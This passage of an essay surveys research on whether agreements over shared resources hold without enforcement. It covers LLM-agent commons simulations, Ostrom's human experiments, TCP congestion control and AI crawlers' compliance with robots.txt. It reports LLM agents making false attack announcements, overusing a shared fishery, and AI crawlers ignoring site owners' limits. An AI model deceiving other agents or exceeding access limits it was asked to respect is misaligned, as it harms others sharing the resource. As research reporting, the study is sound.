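Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, which is probably too strict. An agent that announces an attack and then sees its target build up an army has good reason to change its mind. The 44% therefore measures how unreliable the announcements were, not how often the agents meant to deceive. But an honest change of plan can harm an agent deciding whether to hold back as much as a lie can.

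Unreliable announcements still seemed to help the group. The share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 40% without announcements to 7% with them, although fewer individual agents survived and attacks rose slightly. When agents could also see each neighbor's record of truthfulness, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 54% without permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% with it. The overall rate of false announcements barely changed, so the record seems to have helped in some way other than making the agents more honest.

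In a smaller test with five runs per condition, some agents also saw how much of the biosphere was left. According to the abstract, this information reduced depletion, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. When the biosphere started large, informed agents left 57% of it, compared with 73% for uninformed agents, perhaps because the informed agents could see that it was in no danger.

The announcements were about attacks, not use of the biosphere, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents that report their own consumption. Those agents would have a clearer motive to lie, since an agent that takes 12 units and reports 10 keeps the extra 2 and avoids any response from the others. On a shared computing service, the provider can remove much of the temptation to lie by publishing each agent's metered use, even if it never penalises anyone.

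## Whether agreements hold without sanctions

Agents that can talk can agree to limit their use of a shared resource, but they can still gain by breaking the agreement. Game theorists usually treat such promises as cheap talk and predict that selfish players will ignore them. Thomas Hobbes similarly wrote in *Leviathan* that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this on people by letting some groups talk, some punish each other, and some do both.

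### Eight players and a shared investment

Ostrom (2002) describes the game and its results in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*. Eight players each received tokens every round, 10 in some groups and 25 in others, and split them between a safe investment and a shared one. The shared investment stood for a resource such as a fishery, so the more the group put into it, the less each token earned. Deadman, Schlager and Gimblett (2000) reused the payoffs in a simulation with artificial agents and list them in *Simulating Common Pool Resource Management Experiments with Adaptive Agents*. A token earned 5 cents in the safe investment and 23 − X/4 cents in the shared one, where X was the total number of tokens the group put into it.

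Compared with leaving everything in the safe investment, the group gains

X(18 − X/4) cents.

The group gains the most from the shared investment, 324 cents, when its members put in 36 tokens in total. If all eight players are selfish, each puts in 8 tokens, because a ninth would lower that player's own earnings. The total is then 64 tokens, and the group gains only 128 cents, just over 39% of the maximum. The shared investment starts fresh every round, so overuse costs the group money but can't permanently ruin the resource.

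The players knew the payoffs. In groups without fines, they saw how much the group had put in, but not how much each player had. Nobody enforced their agreements. The table shows the average share of the maximum gain they achieved. The figures in brackets show the share left after paying for punishment.

| What players could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 34% | 21% |
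| Talk once | not given | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 99% | 73% |
| Fine each other | not given | 37% (9%) |
| Talk once and fine each other | not given | 85% (67%) |
| Talk, then vote to allow fines | not given | 93% (90%) |

Players who had 10 tokens each and could talk before every round came close to the maximum without any fines, even though, in theory, selfish players have no reason to keep a promise in a game with a limited number of rounds. When they had to pay for the chance to talk, they still reached about 80% of the maximum.

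Agreements were weaker when players had 25 tokens. Players broke them 25% of the time after a single discussion and 13% of the time when they could talk before every round. The larger endowment makes cheating more profitable. Suppose all eight players agree to put in 5 tokens each, and each gains 40 cents a round. A player with 10 tokens who puts them all in gains 67.5 cents, and the others drop to about 34 cents each. A player with 25 tokens can put in 18 and gain 85.5 cents, and the others drop to about 24 cents each. If the game had no known end, the threat of a permanent return to selfish play would deter the smaller breach at a discount factor of at least 0.53, but the larger one would require at least 0.65.

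Ostrom compares the two endowments to farmers with handsaws and farmers with chainsaws. An artificial agent that can send thousands of requests a minute is closer to the farmer with a chainsaw. The provider of a shared service could therefore make a voluntary agreement easier to keep by capping how fast any one agent can send requests, even if the cap is well above a fair share.

### Why talking helped

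In an experiment by Moir that Ostrom cites, telling players which joint strategy would earn the group the most affected their choices only in the next round. This counts against the idea that talk worked simply by helping players find the best total. Isaac, McCue and Plott had found much the same in a game about contributing to a public good.

Many of the LLM agents in GovSim benefited from being told the sustainable amount, but people who already understood the payoffs seem to have needed a reason to trust each other.

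Talking let participants agree on how much each person should put in, then check whether the group's total matched. When it didn't, groups that talked before every round could complain, although they didn't know whom to blame. So even the version without fines had a mild penalty, because the whole group could be scolded. LLM agents may also respond to scolding. A GPT-4o-mini agent that overfished among DeepSeek agents cut back after they objected.

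The results show that people can keep an agreement without instructions to put the resource first, at least when they know how the resource responds to use and can see the total. This doesn't mean selfishness is enough, because players who earned money only for themselves could still care about fairness or about keeping their word.

### Fines without an agreement

In the groups with fines, players could see what each numbered participant had put in and pay a fee to fine any of them. In theory, purely selfish players would never pay to fine anyone in a game with a last round, but people fined each other significantly more than this predicts. They mostly fined heavy users, though some also seem to have fined players they suspected of fining them.

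When players did not talk, fees and fines used up about three-quarters of the group's gain and left 9% of the maximum, less than groups earned without fines. After one discussion, fees and fines used up about a fifth of the gain. Groups that had voted for fines lost only about 3% of their gain this way, because players broke their agreements 4% of the time and there was little to punish.

The result for self-chosen fines looks very good, but it covers only groups that voted for them, and those groups may already have contained more people who intended to cooperate. After costs, groups that talked once and had fines imposed did slightly worse (67%) than groups that talked before every round and had no fines (73%).

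Later experiments also suggest that talk matters more than punishment. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) reports that letting players punish each other raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not they could also make agreements. Agreements worked significantly better. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes research by a team that included Ostrom, in which people moved figures around a screen to collect shared tokens, and communication again worked better than penalties.

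Whether groups talk or punish first also matters. In *Covenants before the swords*, a study of groups with unequal members, most groups that could talk reached an agreement, and the threat of punishment discouraged people from breaking it. Groups that talked first used far fewer sanctions. When punishment came first, the earlier sanctions made a later agreement less likely. Most agreements aimed at equality, which kept earnings well below the maximum because the members were not equally placed.

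### From fixed rules to norms that agents vote on

Researchers tried to give artificial agents such institutions well before LLM agents existed. In *Axiomatization of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organizing Institutions* (2012), Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis turned Ostrom's design principles into rules that a program can apply. They wrote the rules in the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true after a series of events. A rule might state that a member loses its right to draw on the resource after a second report of taking too much. They reported simulations in which rules based on the principles supported lasting institutions. This showed that the principles were precise enough to program, but the designers had to write the rules.

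LLM agents can propose rules in ordinary language. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a fishery in which agents must learn from experience how their effort affects their later payoffs. In each round, an agent decides how hard to fish and eats a fixed amount. It also sees how a few others have done, and may give up some of its own payoff to punish one of them. Each agent then proposes a norm for the group, the agents vote, and all of them see the winning norm before the next round. Each agent judges for itself whether someone has broken the norm.

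The run ends when the fish run out or the first agent starves. To test what kept groups going, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, and groups that could only learn from each other's success lasted 18. Groups that could only vote lasted 27, and those that also began with selfish norms lasted 38. Learning from successful neighbours can do harm because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock collapses.

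The effect of voting depended heavily on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted about 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other models tested. A norm can also be too restrictive. In a fishery that renewed quickly, groups of smaller models that began with altruistic norms sometimes caught so little that an agent starved.

These tests kept punishment available, so they don't show whether an agreed norm would hold without it. Gupta and colleagues did switch punishment off partway through a run with simple agents, and cooperation then collapsed faster. But fixed formulas determined how those agents responded, and LLM agents might respond differently.

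### Laws that agents write in code

Rehm went further by letting LLM agents write laws that a computer carries out. His simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, uses the lake on which each of five agents needs 7 units a round. After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose one law as a short program. A law can cap catches, move savings between agents, or remove an agent from the group. The system tests each proposal on a copy of the lake and reports any errors, which its proposer gets two attempts to fix. The agents then see a summary and the law's immediate effects before they vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal it.

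Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved. An agent that the others had removed by law didn't count as starved. On a lake with plenty for everyone, law-making raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75.0%. Of 40 matched pairs of runs, 15 had different outcomes, and the group with laws did better in 12 of them.

In a single comparison, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance. After correction for this, p rises to .211, which is weak evidence. The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 groups went from three to one.

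It is also unclear how the laws helped, if they did. Groups with laws took more than the sustainable amount in 19.8% of rounds, almost as often as groups without them (20.8%). The laws may instead have made overfishing less severe or moved savings to agents that would otherwise have starved.

Law-making brought no significant gain when fish were scarce. When the lake had just enough fish to feed everyone over the whole run, the success rate was 5% with or without laws. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56 units and its sustainable yield to 28, enough for only four agents, and 2.5% of groups with laws succeeded, compared with none without them.

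### Why agents voted against removal

In the harshest version, a group that starts with no savings has to shrink or let someone starve. The agents seemed to understand this, since they often drafted laws that removed members. Laws with a named victim made up about 17% of proposals across all three versions of the lake, behind only catch caps and welfare laws, but almost never passed.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
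|---|---|---|
| Catch caps | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal with a named victim | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal at a later time | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Self-interest explains part of this. In the harshest version, agents that a law would remove voted for it only 6% of the time, but agents it would spare did so only 18% of the time, so most of them were also unwilling to remove others. Many of the laws were also drastic. Of the 118 that named the agents to be removed, 91 would have removed at least two at once, although a healthy lake could still have fed four. Only one of those 91 passed.

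The way a law appeared on the ballot strongly affected how agents voted. Rehm took one run's law for removing an agent and changed only when the removal took effect. When the ballot showed a named agent leaving at once, 8% of votes were in favour, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only in some future crisis. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed what the law would do. Showing voters the full code lowered support for both versions but didn't close the gap.

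Delaying a removal seems to affect approval more than leaving the agent to be removed unnamed. An immediate removal that didn't say whom it would affect still won only 15% of votes. But when a removal was delayed, naming the agent to be removed cut approval by 39 percentage points if that agent was the voter and by 5.5 points if it was another agent.

Agents may therefore find it easier to agree on harsh rules early, before they know who will suffer from them. Experiments with people likewise suggest that groups should make agreements before they start punishing. But rules agreed early can still be unfair, because an agent can vote for a general rule expecting someone else to be the victim.

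Adding a sentence to the prompt could also make agents more or less willing to yield. In the fatal shortage, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time without an added sentence, 91% when reminded of their duty to the community, and 2.5% when advised to follow their own interest. This supports the view that agents whose goals yield will make sacrifices that selfish agents refuse, but an operator can undo that willingness with one sentence.

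Rehm gave some groups a common fund of 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for all 12 rounds. The agents could use it only after passing a law to share it out. The fund raised the success rate in the harshest version from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Groups that used extended reasoning without a fund succeeded at the same rate, but every successful group removed at least one agent.

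Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the success rate to only 15%, not a significant improvement. The vote was therefore not the only obstacle. Groups also had to propose suitable laws early enough.

### Steady behaviour and cooperative behaviour

Unlike laws, talk cannot change what an agent is able to do, only what it chooses. It can make those choices more predictable without making them better. For example, if the five agents on the original lake alternate together between taking 10 and 12 units each, they empty it by round four. If talk persuades them all to take 12 every round, their choices become completely predictable, but they empty the lake in round three.

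Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured both effects in four small open models. Pairs of agents played ten-round games with two possible actions. The four games ranged from one in which selfish players have a reason to exploit each other to one in which their interests coincide. In some runs, each agent sent a one-sentence message before each choice.

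Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time on average without messages, and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made behaviour steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five. Much of the average came from Qwen and Granite models, which switched more than 90% of the time without messages. The switching rate fell by only 14.5 percentage points for the Gemma models and 8.3 for the Falcon models.

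The agents also cooperated more, choosing the action that benefits both players when both take it about 18 to 23 percentage points more often, and their average payoffs rose in all four games. The gain in steadiness was larger. We can't infer from either result how a group would treat a resource that can run out, because in a two-player game an agent knows exactly who let it down, and a bad round doesn't shrink the payoffs available in the next.

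Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, study a setting closer to a shared resource. Two agents buy materials from a common pool, each for projects that only it can see. Each can send up to five messages before they choose their purchases at the same time. If together they ask for more of any material than the pool holds, both get nothing that round.

The table compares pairs of the same model with and without talk.

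| | Agents' best plans conflict | Agents' best plans are compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed within supply, no talk | 21.8% | 61.5% |
| Stayed within supply, with talk | 69.5% | 91.2% |
| Share of best joint reward, no talk | 18.0% | 56.8% |
| Share of best joint reward, with talk | 63.2% | 87.2% |

Talk helped a great deal even when the agents' plans were compatible. Such agents can still make choices that together exceed the supply, so not every failure without talk comes from greed. Groups in GovSim also overused their resource more when Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat.

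The agents still asked for too much in about 30% of the rounds in which their plans conflicted. The pool refilled after each round, so they could learn from overdrawing it, and they earned something in 83% of the rounds that followed an overdraw. If one overdraw had destroyed the pool, a pair with a 30% failure rate would have lasted only about three rounds on average.

Every model could find a good plan on its own when it knew both agents' projects, so the failures didn't come from an inability to find one. In conversation, agents stuck to early proposals, split things equally when another division would have yielded more, and lost track of what they had promised. An agent that forgets its promise may look like a cheater to its partner, but punishing it would not necessarily improve its memory. A written record of the agreement that both agents see before they act might help more.

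Pairs of different models often did better than pairs of the same model. When plans conflicted, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent paired with a GPT-5 mini agent overdrew in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% for two Claude agents and 22.7% for two GPT agents. Yao and colleagues suggest that varied behaviour helps when goals clash. Copies that reason alike may be more likely to insist on the same materials at the same time.

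### People and language models with a greedy neighbour

A promise only helps if the other agent can respond to it. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) put groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents in a six-tree orchard with a bot that kept harvesting unsustainably whatever anyone said. Apples grew back faster on trees with more apples left, and a tree disappeared permanently if someone took its last apple. The researchers also removed apples at random one to three times per game.

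The people left more apples and trees in the orchard than the GPT-4 agents did, even though both collected apples at similar rates. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest, as a plausible explanation, that people spared the last apples on a tree while the GPT-4 agents tended to take them.

Talking made little difference to the people but helped the GPT-4 agents preserve more of the orchard, though still less than the people did. The result for people seems to conflict with the investment game, in which talking helped them greatly. Players may have needed less discussion in the orchard because the rule about the last apple gave everyone an obvious limit. Players could also attack, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think that groups with communication probably restricted the bot's access to apples. If so, the agreements worked partly by excluding an agent that would never have joined them.

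The comparison provides little evidence about current models because GPT-4 is old. Its agents also worked from written descriptions of a map that people could see on a screen, so the gap could come from poor spatial understanding as well as weaker restraint.

### Whether a self-chosen sanction is voluntary

Much of the best evidence that agreements hold comes from groups that could also punish violators. Whether those groups relied on a voluntary convention depends on who imposed the penalty. Agents that punish each other, for instance by refusing to trade with an offender, are still following a convention.

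The fines in the investment game are a less clear case, because they are hard to describe as voluntary for everyone they bound. The players adopted them by majority vote and decided whom to fine, but the experimenters deducted the money, so nobody could refuse to pay. For a player who voted against fines, the result worked much like a law. Hardin's idea of mutual coercion covers this arrangement.

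Rehm's laws go further, because the simulation enforces them. By default, it takes back everything an agent catches above its cap, and it also enforces the group's decisions to remove an agent. The agents choose the rules but don't need restraint to keep them. Any improvement therefore shows what agents can do when a platform will enforce whatever they agree on. The groups that could only talk are the better test of voluntary restraint, and they succeeded in just over half of the runs on the plentiful lake.

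Even a selfish agent can have a good reason to accept a penalty that might fall on itself. Suppose the agents on the lake consider a fine of 2 units for taking 12, and their monitoring wrongly flags a compliant agent 2% of the time. An honest agent then loses an average of 0.04 units a round to mistaken fines, but it loses 0.8 units each time another agent breaches the agreement. It gains from the fine if the fine prevents more than one breach every 20 rounds. An agent that plans to cheat has more reason to vote against the fine, so the votes may also be evidence of what the others intend.

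With artificial agents, it is also unclear whose consent counts. The operator is usually the one harmed when its agent pays a fine or loses access to a service. But one sentence in an LLM agent's prompt can completely change its vote, so the vote alone is poor evidence that the operator would accept the penalty. If operators want the agreement to be voluntary for them too, they should decide in advance which penalties their agents may accept, and the agents should tell each other these limits before voting.

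## Two voluntary conventions on the internet: congestion control and crawler rules

Software already follows voluntary conventions about shared resources. Computers sending data over the internet slow down when a link is overloaded, and many web crawlers respect limits that website owners request. Operators can usually ignore either convention without penalty. Senders have still largely followed congestion control for almost forty years, but the crawler rules have come under strain as AI companies collect more data.

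### How senders share a link

Computers send data in small packets. When a link is busy, routers (the machines that pass packets along) hold new packets in a queue and drop any that arrive when the queue is full. The receiver acknowledges each packet that arrives. If an acknowledgement doesn't come in time, the sender resends the packet.

In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley only 400 yards apart fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Jacobson and Karels traced much of the internet's congestion to the senders' software. Its timers could handle delays only while the network ran at 30% of its capacity or less. Above that, senders treated late packets as lost and sent them again, which lengthened the queues and delayed more packets.

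Jacobson and Karels improved the timers and limited how many packets each sender could have in transit. As long as no packet goes missing, the sender raises its limit by one packet per round trip, the time for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to come back. When a packet goes missing, the sender halves its limit. These rules took only three lines of code and became part of TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which most programs use to send data.

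Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 units, and they start at rates of 20 and 60. Both raise their rates by the same amount until the total reaches 100. Then both lose packets and halve their rates.

| | First sender | Second sender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| First peak | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| After halving | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Second peak | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| After halving | 20 | 30 | 50 |
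| Third peak | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Halving cuts the faster sender's rate by more, while both rates rise by the same amount, so the gap at the peaks shrinks from 40 to 20 to 10. Neither sender needs information about the link's capacity, the number of other senders or their rates. If a third sender joins, all three move towards a third of the link each. If the two senders instead raised their rates by the same percentage, the gap would never close, because they would reach 25 and 75 at every peak.

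Chiu and Jain proved in 1989 that rules of this kind lead to equal rates, but their proof assumes that both senders have the same delay and lose packets at the same moment, as Philip, Seshan and colleagues point out in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*. In practice, a sender with a 20-millisecond round trip raises its rate five times as often as one with a 100-millisecond round trip. Jacobson and Karels had already accepted that senders could keep total use within capacity but couldn't ensure fair shares, because only the routers, where the traffic meets, have enough information to do that.

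### When a sender does not back off

Suppose the second sender never halves its rate. At the first peak, it has 70 units and the first sender has 30. Only the first sender halves its rate, to 15, and then both add 7.5 units to fill the gap. The first sender's peaks fall from 30 to 22.5 to 16.9, and by the tenth peak it has about 2 units.

The link still carries 100 units at each peak, so cheating here only changes who gets them. But a sender that ignores congestion can also waste capacity. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, reports a simulation in which such a sender shares a link with three TCP connections. That sender's packets then have to cross a second link with only about 9% of the shared link's capacity. The figures below are percentages of the shared link's capacity.

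| Rate of the sender that ignores congestion | Amount it delivers | Amount the three TCP connections deliver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | 8.4% | 87.1% | 95.5% |
| 26.3% | 8.4% | 64.5% | 72.8% |
| 58.4% | 8.4% | 32.8% | 41.2% |
| 87.6% | 8.4% | 11.3% | 19.7% |
| 131.5% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 10.7% |

At the higher rates, most of this sender's packets cross the shared link but are dropped before the second link. Sending fifteen times as fast gets no more of its packets delivered, and it cuts the total delivered to about a ninth.

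Floyd worried that vendors would compete to offer a "faster TCP", each version more aggressive than the last, until the internet was always congested. Her worry applies the selection argument against restraint to software. A program can also take more bandwidth without changing TCP, by opening several connections at once. If every connection gets an equal share, a program with five connections gets 83% of a link it shares with a program that has one.

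Floyd wasn't very worried about a few senders ignoring congestion, because the internet carries so many connections that any few of them pose only a limited risk to the whole network. The danger would come from large numbers of such senders. The internet is therefore less vulnerable to a single agent than the lake, where one agent can take everything.

*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) analyzes a game in which each sender changes its own rules to send as much data as possible. The equilibrium was reasonably efficient with an older version of TCP and routers that drop packets only when the queue is full, but very inefficient with newer versions of TCP. A likely reason is that the older version recovered slowly from losing several packets at once, so a sender that transmitted too fast mostly hurt itself.

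Akella and colleagues found that a simple change to the routers could restore efficiency. The change builds on a method called CHOKe, in which a router compares each arriving packet with a random one from its queue and drops both if they belong to the same connection. Heavy senders therefore lose more packets, and the router doesn't need to record anyone's use.

### Newer algorithms on the same links

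Many senders have since replaced the 1988 rules with newer algorithms, and two of these, Cubic and BBR, now dominate web servers. Cubic still slows down when packets are lost, but BBR, which Google released in 2016, relies mainly on its own estimates of capacity and delay. *New CC Algorithms* (2024), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, acknowledges that developers deployed both widely without waiting for the IETF to publish a specification.

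BBR had a flaw that appeared only when more connections shared a link. Google had shown that one BBR connection competing with one Cubic connection took 40% of the link, less than an equal share. But when researchers added more Cubic connections, the BBR connection still took 40%. With 16 Cubic connections, each got under 4%, although an equal share would have been almost 6%. Google then revised BBR, although nobody could have forced it to. The problem may not be fully solved, since Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, found that the two algorithms' rates often fluctuate when they compete, which makes the shares less fair.

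The algorithm only partly determines how a service behaves. In *Prudentia*, Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) ran pairs of popular services over links of 8 and 50 megabits per second and compared the bandwidth each service received with its fair share, which is half the link unless one service needs less. For example, a YouTube video needs at most 13 megabits per second, so the other service's fair share of the faster link is 37.

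The losing service in a pair got 72% of its fair share on average. YouTube uses BBR but was among the least aggressive services, and on the slower link most of its rivals got more than their fair share. The file-sharing service Mega was the most aggressive. On the faster link, its rivals got 63% of their fair share on average, and one got only 16%. Mega opens five connections at once, as Floyd had feared, but that alone would leave a rival with one connection about 33% of its fair share, so something else probably contributed to the 16% result.

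### Why senders have largely kept to the convention

Programs often share the internet's capacity unevenly, but the congestion collapse of 1986 hasn't recurred. Enforcement isn't the main reason, since most internet providers do little to police how fast their customers' programs send data.

Senders probably follow congestion control mainly because it comes with the operating system, so a programmer who opens an ordinary connection gets it automatically. Cheating takes extra work, and few users know how to do it. For many years nearly every sender ran much the same algorithm, which also made it easy to predict how they would share a link.

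Senders also get feedback quickly enough to respond to lost packets about 20 times a second on a path with a 50-millisecond round trip. Packet loss depends directly on how full the link is, unlike the signal the learning agents in the simulated fishery coordinated on, which had nothing to do with the fish. A sender can respond to packet loss without knowing whether the others are following the convention.

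Finally, senders often gain little from cheating. A high-definition film needs about 50 megabits per second at most, so in a home with a 300-megabit connection, a video service gains nothing by crowding out other traffic. Overfilling the queue also delays a sender's own packets. Philip, Seshan and colleagues add that a large company's connections often compete with each other, and that companies hold back partly so that their rivals will do the same, which resembles a convention based on long-run self-interest. Bad publicity also encourages restraint, as it did with BBR.

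Companies weaken the incentive for restraint by rewarding engineers for making their own pages load faster, not for leaving room for other traffic. Vegas, an algorithm proposed in 1994, shared links well with copies of itself and kept delays short. But it was more restrained than ordinary TCP and got so little capacity alongside it that developers abandoned Vegas, though TCP's usual level of restraint survived. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2024) proposes making each sender's share independent of its algorithm, so that capacity would no longer be divided according to how much restraint each sender shows.

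### A file that asks crawlers to hold back

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to collect training data or look up answers. Each download uses some of the server's capacity, which the site's owner pays for and its readers also need. The common-pool resource is therefore the server rather than the text, which downloading doesn't use up.

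Since 1994, website owners have been able to post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Many owners also use it to ask crawlers to wait a certain time between visits, although this isn't part of the official standard. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, which standardized the practice in 2022, says crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

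Search engines used to give sites a good reason to admit their crawlers by sending them readers. That exchange may be weakening. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new system of consent and payment, cites a Pew study of 68,879 Google searches in March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, since the searches that produce summaries may be different kinds of questions.

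Site owners have responded by tightening their crawler rules. According to *terms.txt*, the share of text that is off limits to AI crawlers rose between April 2023 and April 2024 from almost none to more than 5% in the collections studied, and to over a quarter on the most actively maintained sites.

### How far AI crawlers comply

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested compliance with robots.txt files at Duke University in early 2025. On one busy site, they posted a normal file and then three stricter ones, each for two weeks. The first strict file asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second limited most of them to one section of the site, and the third banned most of them from every page.

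Average compliance across all crawler types fell from 62% with the delay to 31% with the partial ban and 26% with the full ban. The 62% overstates obedience, because many crawlers already visited slowly under the normal file. The table shows the results for some well-known AI crawlers and whether their operators had publicly promised to respect robots.txt.

| Crawler | Promise | 30-second delay | Partial ban | Full ban |
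|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The promises were not binding, but they helped predict which crawlers would comply. Among the crawlers that Kim and colleagues list individually, 11 of the 18 whose operators had promised to comply did so at least 90% of the time under the full ban. None of the five whose operators had made no such promise complied more than 38% of the time.

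Some apparent breaches of robots.txt may come from impostors. A crawler states its own name, so an operator can give it the name of a respected crawler in the hope of better access. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which reviews earlier research, reports moderate compliance by AI crawlers and attributes some of the breaches to false names. It also cites a study which found that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file.

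Other crawlers may never have seen the rules. In both tests with bans, 15 of 47 crawlers didn't open the robots.txt file. Google's guideline is to check the file every 24 hours, but on other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it consistently even once a week. A site owner who changes the rules during an overload may therefore wait days for any effect, while a TCP sender responds to congestion in a fraction of a second.

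These results come from one university over a few weeks, and crawlers may behave differently now. They are also counts of breaches and don't measure the harm each one did. A crawler that opens ten forbidden pages a day burdens a site much less than one that requests only permitted pages but thousands of them a minute.

### The load on Wikimedia, and the turn to blocking and payment

In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) describe that burden on Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. They report growing demand for its content, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. In a passage quoted by the blog Pixel Envy, they say that the bandwidth used to download these files had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs that collect images for AI models.

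Crawlers are also more expensive to serve than readers. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to its readers, but crawlers often request obscure pages that must come from its main data centres, which costs more. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports Wikimedia's finding that bots account for 65% of this expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views, so a bot generates about three and a half times as much of it per page view as a person does.

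A delay rule can greatly slow a large crawler. At one file every 30 seconds, downloading everything on Wikimedia Commons would take about 137 years. The rule also limits each crawler but not their combined load. A thousand crawlers that each wait 30 seconds between requests still send about 33 requests a second in total. Unlike TCP senders, crawlers that follow robots.txt don't slow down as more of them join.

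Some of the load is easy to avoid. The software developer Simon Willison points out that Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads, so there is little excuse for crawling it page by page. Even an operator that cares only about collecting the data could use those downloads, and the many that don't seem careless as well as greedy.

Many sites no longer rely on crawlers to follow their rules voluntarily. Some block the network addresses of troublesome crawlers, but an operator can switch to new addresses. Others use puzzles meant to tell people from machines, but AI systems now solve these easily. A newer method makes each visitor's computer do a small calculation before it receives a page. If the calculation takes one second, a reader who opens 20 pages waits 20 seconds in total, while a crawler that downloads a million pages needs almost 12 days of computing time.

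Blocking can also affect the wrong visitors. In slides for an IETF meeting, Wikimedia explains that anyone can pretend to be a particular AI crawler, and that countermeasures may affect everyone who reuses the content. Wikimedia doesn't want to restrict access to Wikipedia, so it asks heavy users to help pay for the infrastructure, for instance through its Wikimedia Enterprise service. *terms.txt* proposes extending consent and payment to AI agents across the web. It argues that robots.txt only expresses a preference, and that newer files such as ai.txt and llms.txt also lack enforcement.

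### How the two conventions differ

| | Congestion control | robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal comes first | Most senders give way automatically when packets go missing | The crawler's operator decides when to give way |
| How visible the limit is | Unknown in advance, but overuse soon causes packet loss | Written down, but many crawlers don't read it |
| How visible breaches are | Hard to detect without a controlled test | Recorded in the site's logs, but often under a name that may be false |
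| What stands behind it | Delays, bad publicity and the risk that rivals will respond in kind | Blocking, bad publicity and possibly legal action |

Congestion control is the more successful of the two conventions, even though its limit is less certain. A TCP sender has no direct measure of how much a link can carry, which can change from one second to the next. It finds the limit by exceeding it slightly, which is safe because the link works normally again once the senders slow down. So a convention can survive a great deal of uncertainty about the resource if mistakes do little harm and a warning comes quickly. On the lake, overuse destroys the fish that would have replaced the catch, so the same trial and error could wipe out the stock.

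Congestion control also survives without much monitoring. Other users of a link notice only that their own connections are slow, and even Google's engineers missed the flaw in BBR. Site owners can see far more of what crawlers do, but that doesn't help much when they can't tell who broke the rules. This fits the earlier finding that agents with a fixed habit of yielding need less information about each other than agents that hold back only if the others do.

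The comparison somewhat supports the view that individual goals must yield, since TCP builds yielding into the sender while robots.txt leaves it to the crawler's operator. But TCP puts the network before the user's task only in a limited way. It slows down when packets go missing and otherwise sends as fast as it can, which usually serves the user well too.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most. Congestion control has better defaults, faster signals and smaller gains from cheating, and any one of these might explain its success. Providers have also added a great deal of capacity since 1986, so the convention may have held partly because there was less congestion to control. The effect of enforcement is also hard to judge, because sites started blocking crawlers after crawlers had already begun to ignore their requests. And people remember the conventions that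 lasted long enough to become standards, so a search for examples will tend to miss those that failed early.

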